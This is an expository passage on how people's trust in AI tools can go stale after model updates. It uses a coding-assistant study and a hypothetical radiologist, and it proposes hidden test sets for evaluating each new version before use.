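A person's trust can also be well calibrated to a model that has since changed. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who at first relies on a coding assistant, checks its work more closely after it makes mistakes, and relaxes again as it proves reliable. A trust score taken at one moment would miss these changes. The paper draws on a workshop with 70 participants, who named the lack of theory about human-AI interaction as the most common barrier to progress and said that how quickly AI systems change made this problem worse.

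An update can even turn good judgement into a source of errors. Suppose the radiologist has learned that her program is right about only 60% of the blurred scans it marks, and an update raises this to 95%. Doubting those marks used to help her catch many errors, but now most of the marks she rejects are correct. She may need months to notice, because she rarely learns whether a mark she rejected was right.

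The hospital could find out much faster by keeping a set of scans with known diagnoses, hidden from the developer, and running each new version on them before any radiologist uses it. With 200 blurred scans, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 95% would mean 190 correct readings instead of 120, a difference far too large to be chance. The hospital could then tell the radiologist which of her doubts are out of date.
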